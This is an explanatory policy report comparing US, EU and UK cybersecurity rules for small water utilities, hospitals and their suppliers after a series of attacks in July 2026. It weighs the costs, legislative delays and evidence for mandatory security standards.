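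In 2024, nearly 70% of the water utilities that federal officials inspected violated basic security standards, Morgan Lewis reports. The EPA inspects only a tiny fraction of utilities each year, so a manager who ignores even the existing requirements is unlikely to be penalized.

### The 2023 attempt

EPA tried to close the gap in March 2023 without a new law. State officials already inspect the wells, pumps, tanks and treatment equipment of community water systems, usually every three years, in what are called sanitary surveys. An EPA memorandum interpreted the existing rules as also requiring inspectors to check the security of the operational technology (OT). This looked economical because the inspectors were going to visit anyway, and it covered small systems as well as large ones.

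Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court, arguing that EPA had exceeded its authority and skipped the procedure for making a new rule. AWWA and the National Rural Water Association joined the case on the states' side. Water associations also doubted that inspectors whose expertise was in wells and chlorine could assess a computer network. The court put the memorandum on hold in July 2023 and EPA withdrew it that October, so the court never ruled on whether EPA had interpreted the law correctly. Sabin cites the episode as an example of the legal, political and funding obstacles that security requirements keep facing.

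If the memorandum had survived, most community systems would have had one of these inspections in the 40 months before the July 2026 attacks. An inspector with a one-page checklist could have asked whether the controls had an internet connection and whether anyone had changed the password. Some inspectors would have missed a modem that the utility had forgotten, and states would have needed time to train them. But the July attackers relied on weaknesses that inspectors can find with a short checklist.

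### Proposals since the July attacks

On 10 August, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act. It would let EPA order utilities to fix vulnerabilities the agency identifies, and would require security evaluations at large utilities (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). Kramer and colleagues add that it would set tiered standards and dedicate $600 million a year to water security. That is more than twice the earlier estimate for monitoring every smaller system.

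Republicans and industry groups have long resisted such standards. Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for water, called the attacks "frightening" but told Willson that the answer was more resources. Capito and a Democratic colleague, Sheldon Whitehouse, said a bipartisan water bill the committee approved in July would help. *Cyberattacks on US water systems raise alarms* (St. George, 2026) reported that local leaders were also urging Congress to act. Schiff's office said it might attach the Water Cyber Shield Act to a larger package before the end of the year. Congress does not appear to have voted on the act yet.

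An older proposal follows the electricity model more closely. A House bill from 2024, reintroduced in 2025, would create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization. Industry specialists would draft security standards, and EPA would approve and oversee them. AWWA supports the idea. People who run water plants are less likely to write a standard requiring a patch that stops the pumps, but they also have an interest in keeping their duties light. The bill covers only systems serving at least 3,300 people, so it would leave out Braham as well. It does not seem to have become law.

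The Trump administration says it will increasingly leave the protection of infrastructure to states and local governments. *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Threaten Water Sector, Experts Say* (Willson, 2026) reports that David Hinchman of GAO told a House hearing in May that the administration had not explained how this would work. Some states already have their own rules. New Jersey has required water systems with more than 500 connections to run a cybersecurity programme since 2017. New York proposed rules in July 2025 for systems serving more than 3,300 people, with extra duties for those serving more than 50,000. The proposal's current status is unclear.

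New York has gone further with hospitals. Since October 2024 they have had to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a year later they also had to have a full security programme and someone to run it. That person can work for an outside firm, which makes the rule more practical for hospitals that cannot recruit a security chief.

### The proposed rule for hospitals

Hospitals are already subject to a federal security rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health-privacy law. The rule covers providers, insurers and "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. It labels many measures "addressable", meaning a hospital can use an alternative, or sometimes do nothing, if it documents why the measure would be unreasonable. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to end most of this discretion in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity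 of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025).

The proposal would require hospitals to encrypt patient data, ask for a second proof of identity at login and separate their networks, with limited exceptions to the first two requirements, according to Hunton's *HHS Announces Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Update the HIPAA Security Rule*. Hospitals would also have to keep an inventory of their equipment, install critical patches within 15 days and be able to restore essential systems within 72 hours. The patching deadline addresses a weakness that Microsoft commonly found when it assessed rural hospitals.

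HIPAA Journal reports that HHS expected the changes to cost $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion in all. That total covers clinics, insurers and suppliers as well as hospitals. HIPAA Journal expects small and rural providers to suffer most, because they have little money to divert from patient care.

In December 2025 more than 100 health organisations, led by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, asked the government to withdraw the proposal. CHIME's head, Russell Branzell, said "rigid technical mandates" would add cost without much improving security, according to McKeon in TechTarget. CHIME had earlier warned that the rule could threaten the financial stability of American health care. The signatories included Cleveland Clinic and Yale New Haven Health, so the objections did not come only from hospitals short of money.

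Other groups wanted changes rather than withdrawal. The American Hospital Association did not sign the letter but asked for the requirements to be voluntary and objected to the 72-hour deadline for restoring systems, according to *The hospital cyber crackdown explained* in Becker's Hospital Review. The 28 days of disruption at Sky Lakes show how hard that deadline could be to meet. 24x7 Magazine reported that HIMSS, another health IT association, asked HHS to scale the requirements for small practices and to consult critical access hospitals.

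Suppliers of electronic health records complained that parts of the proposal were vague. According to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the proposal calls for encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, which leaves hospitals to guess what the law requires. The association wants HHS to cite an existing set of health-sector guidelines. A small hospital would find a named document much easier to follow, but somebody would have to keep it current. HHS last updated the main guidelines in 2023, before AI could carry out attacks like those in recent tests.

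HHS has since moved its target for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long term" action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the department has nearly 5,000 public comments to consider. The new date is not binding, but if HHS meets it and gives hospitals the planned 180 days to comply, the new duties will start in about January 2028, three years after the proposal, and the old rule will remain in force until then.

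A rough calculation shows why hospitals resist the full package. About 4% of American hospitals suffered a ransomware attack between 2016 and 2021, or roughly 0.67% a year. If every attack cost the $10 million that Sky Lakes spent, a hospital's expected loss would be about $67,000 a year, and even perfect security would save it no more than that. The attack rate, though not the cost, may be higher now. Microsoft estimated that closing the basic gaps at a rural hospital would cost less than $40,000. If that work prevented half of the attacks, it would pay for itself in little more than a year. A demanding programme with permanent staff would not pay for itself unless its benefits were taken to include the patients it saved.

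### Reporting attacks

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022 requires operators of important services to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but it does not require them to improve their security. The reporting duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP White Hacking Healthcare* (August 2025) warned that the rule might miss its October 2025 deadline by more than a few months. The rule did miss the deadline, and it is unclear whether CISA has finished it since.

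CISA's 2024 draft incident-reporting rule covered critical access hospitals, water systems serving more than 3,300 people and local governments with at least 50,000 residents. It also covered makers and integrators of industrial control equipment of any size. Braham would not have had to report its stopped pump under either the water or the local government threshold, but an integrator would have had to report a serious intrusion into its own systems.

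Better reporting would have helped in July, because a federal agency needs early reports to see that failures in different towns belong to one campaign. But a plant's only operator may have to fill in a form while running the pumps by hand, so a short phone call should be enough to meet the first deadline.

### Europe's approach to small operators and their suppliers

The European Union's NIS2 directive sets binding security and reporting duties for organisations in many sectors, including water and health. It has applied since October 2024 (Slaughter and May, *What will the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mean for your organisation*, 2025), though many member states were late in passing national laws to implement it. NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, and each country decides whether to include local governments. It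 therefore usually doesn't cover a village waterworks, but it directly covers large managed service providers.

Britain's existing regulations apply to drinking-water suppliers that serve at least 200,000 people. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add medium and large managed service providers. They would have to manage the risks to their systems, report serious incidents within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72. They would also have to notify customers likely to be harmed by an incident, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). This would help small clients, which may have no other way of learning that an intruder has reached their provider. But a warning to change passwords looks much like a fraudulent email, so clients need to be able to check it by calling a number they already trust.

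Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill exempts MSPs below the same size limits as NIS2. A minister told the House of Lords that the rules would cover fewer than one in 10 MSPs, but that these earn about 97.6% of the industry's revenue, according to a transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The minister concluded that the bill would protect almost all MSP customers.

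Exempt managed service providers (MSPs) earn only 2.4% of MSP revenue, but they may serve a larger share of customers, because small customers pay less and may be more likely to hire small providers. If the average client of an exempt MSP paid a twentieth as much as the average client of a regulated one, exempt MSPs would serve a third of all customers.

Regulators could still designate a small managed service provider (MSP) as a "critical supplier". The likely test is whether its failure would significantly disrupt an essential or digital service that the law already covers, according to Solicitors Journal's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. An MSP that works only for parish councils would probably not qualify, since local government is not a regulated sector.

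The bill's MSP duties also exclude companies that supply industrial control systems, even if those companies maintain and patch the systems, according to the UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025). A regulated water company must still secure the equipment it relies on. But the duties do not cover the kind of contractor that may have set up many of the sites attacked in July in the same weak way.

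One proposed amendment would have limited how many customers in a sector one MSP could serve, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026). In the invented example of 100 towns, a cap of 25 would stop one intrusion from reaching all of them. However, a duty to keep clients' accounts separate would provide much of the same protection at lower cost.

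Ministers have added to the bill since the summer. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes new powers to restrict risky technology suppliers. In July an opposition peer complained that the bill did not seem to mention AI, and on 19 October the government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The House of Lords will consider the latest changes on 7 December 2026. Even after the bill becomes law, the MSP duties will not take effect until detailed regulations are made.

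| Rule | Small operators | Suppliers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to assess water risks | Exempt up to 3,300 people | Not covered | In force |
| HIPAA update | Hospitals of every size | Those that handle patient data | Final rule planned for July 2027 |
| CIRCIA reporting (2024 draft) | Some covered, including critical access hospitals | Includes industrial equipment makers and integrators | Missed October 2025 deadline |
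| NIS2 | Mostly exempt | Medium and large MSPs | Applies since October 2024 |
| British bill | Little change | Medium and large MSPs | Still before Parliament |

### Duties, money and who should bear them

Supporters of binding rules argue that voluntary advice has not worked. Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, told Willson that the July attackers exploited the absence of basic controls that experts had known about for decades. Free guidance was available throughout. A utility that ignores it puts residents and hospitals at risk as well as itself. Limits on contaminants are already mandatory for the same reason.

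Opponents reply that a legal duty does not provide the staff or money to meet it. If compliance cost a town of 3,000 people $30,000 a year, each resident would pay $10 a year, or the town would have to spend less on something else, such as replacing pipes. A hospital that is losing money might close a service to cover the cost. Opponents also expect compliance to become paperwork, and the existing duty on water utilities partly supports this, since a utility can satisfy it with documents alone.

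Both sides accept that small utilities lack capacity. Capito said they "don't know what to ask for", and Schiff and Klobuchar's bill includes funding. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to impose requirements on utilities before they get help. Delay is also a problem. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that advice alone will not keep up with attackers, but he also complained of "multiyear legislative processes", of which the HIPAA update is a good example.

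The usual compromise is to scale duties to an operator's size, which spares small operators the cost but also exempts the organisations with the weakest security. The most urgent duties would be better tied to whether equipment is exposed to the internet than to the population served. A law could forbid all water utilities from leaving a controller open to the internet or protected only by a default password, and require nothing more of the smallest ones. By the earlier estimate, disconnecting 10 controllers takes about 20 hours. The regulator could scan the internet for exposed equipment instead of asking for documents, though it might not be able to tell who owned a controller it found. Utilities like Braham would still have to pay for the extra visits to a disconnected plant.

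Another option is for security requirements to take effect only when funding arrives. This addresses the complaint about unfunded mandates, but the main federal grant programme has already lapsed once, and a requirement tied to such a fund could lapse with it. This approach therefore suits one-time repairs better than ongoing monitoring.

Security requirements for suppliers place the least burden on small operators. The HIPAA proposal would require multi-factor authentication at companies such as Change Healthcare, where the lack of it helped attackers in 2024. Change's owner could easily afford to comply.

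The EU also regulates equipment makers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting (Flack 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*). From December 2027, new products must also have secure factory settings. If a manufacturer spent $5 million on safer settings and sold 100,000 controllers, the cost would be $50 per controller. American towns could benefit too if manufacturers sold the same version everywhere. The rules will do little for controllers already in use, and some makers may drop old products rather than keep patching them.

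### Do mandatory rules reduce attacks?

There is little evidence on whether regulation can raise the minimum level of security. The minister told the Lords that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, the British government's scheme for basic security, were 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. But certification is voluntary for most organisations, and those that seek it probably take more care anyway. Insurance claims also miss attacks on organisations without insurance, which may include many of the weakest. The figure suggests that basic precautions work, but it does not show that they would work equally well at a reluctant utility forced to adopt them.

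Comparisons between industries or states are also inconclusive. Electricity companies have had binding rules for much longer than water utilities, but they also have more money and specialist staff, so any difference in security may not be due to the rules. New Jersey had a water security law before July 2026, and attackers still hit two systems there. Without knowing whether the law covered those two, or how many attacks it prevented elsewhere, nobody can tell whether it helped.

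The American threshold of 3,300 people offers a better test. A utility serving 3,400 people is much like one serving 3,200, but only the larger one has to assess its risks. Researchers could compare how common exposed controllers and default passwords are at a few hundred utilities on either side of the threshold. If the two groups had similar results, a duty to write assessments would be hard to defend, though a duty to disconnect equipment might still work. No such study appears to be public.
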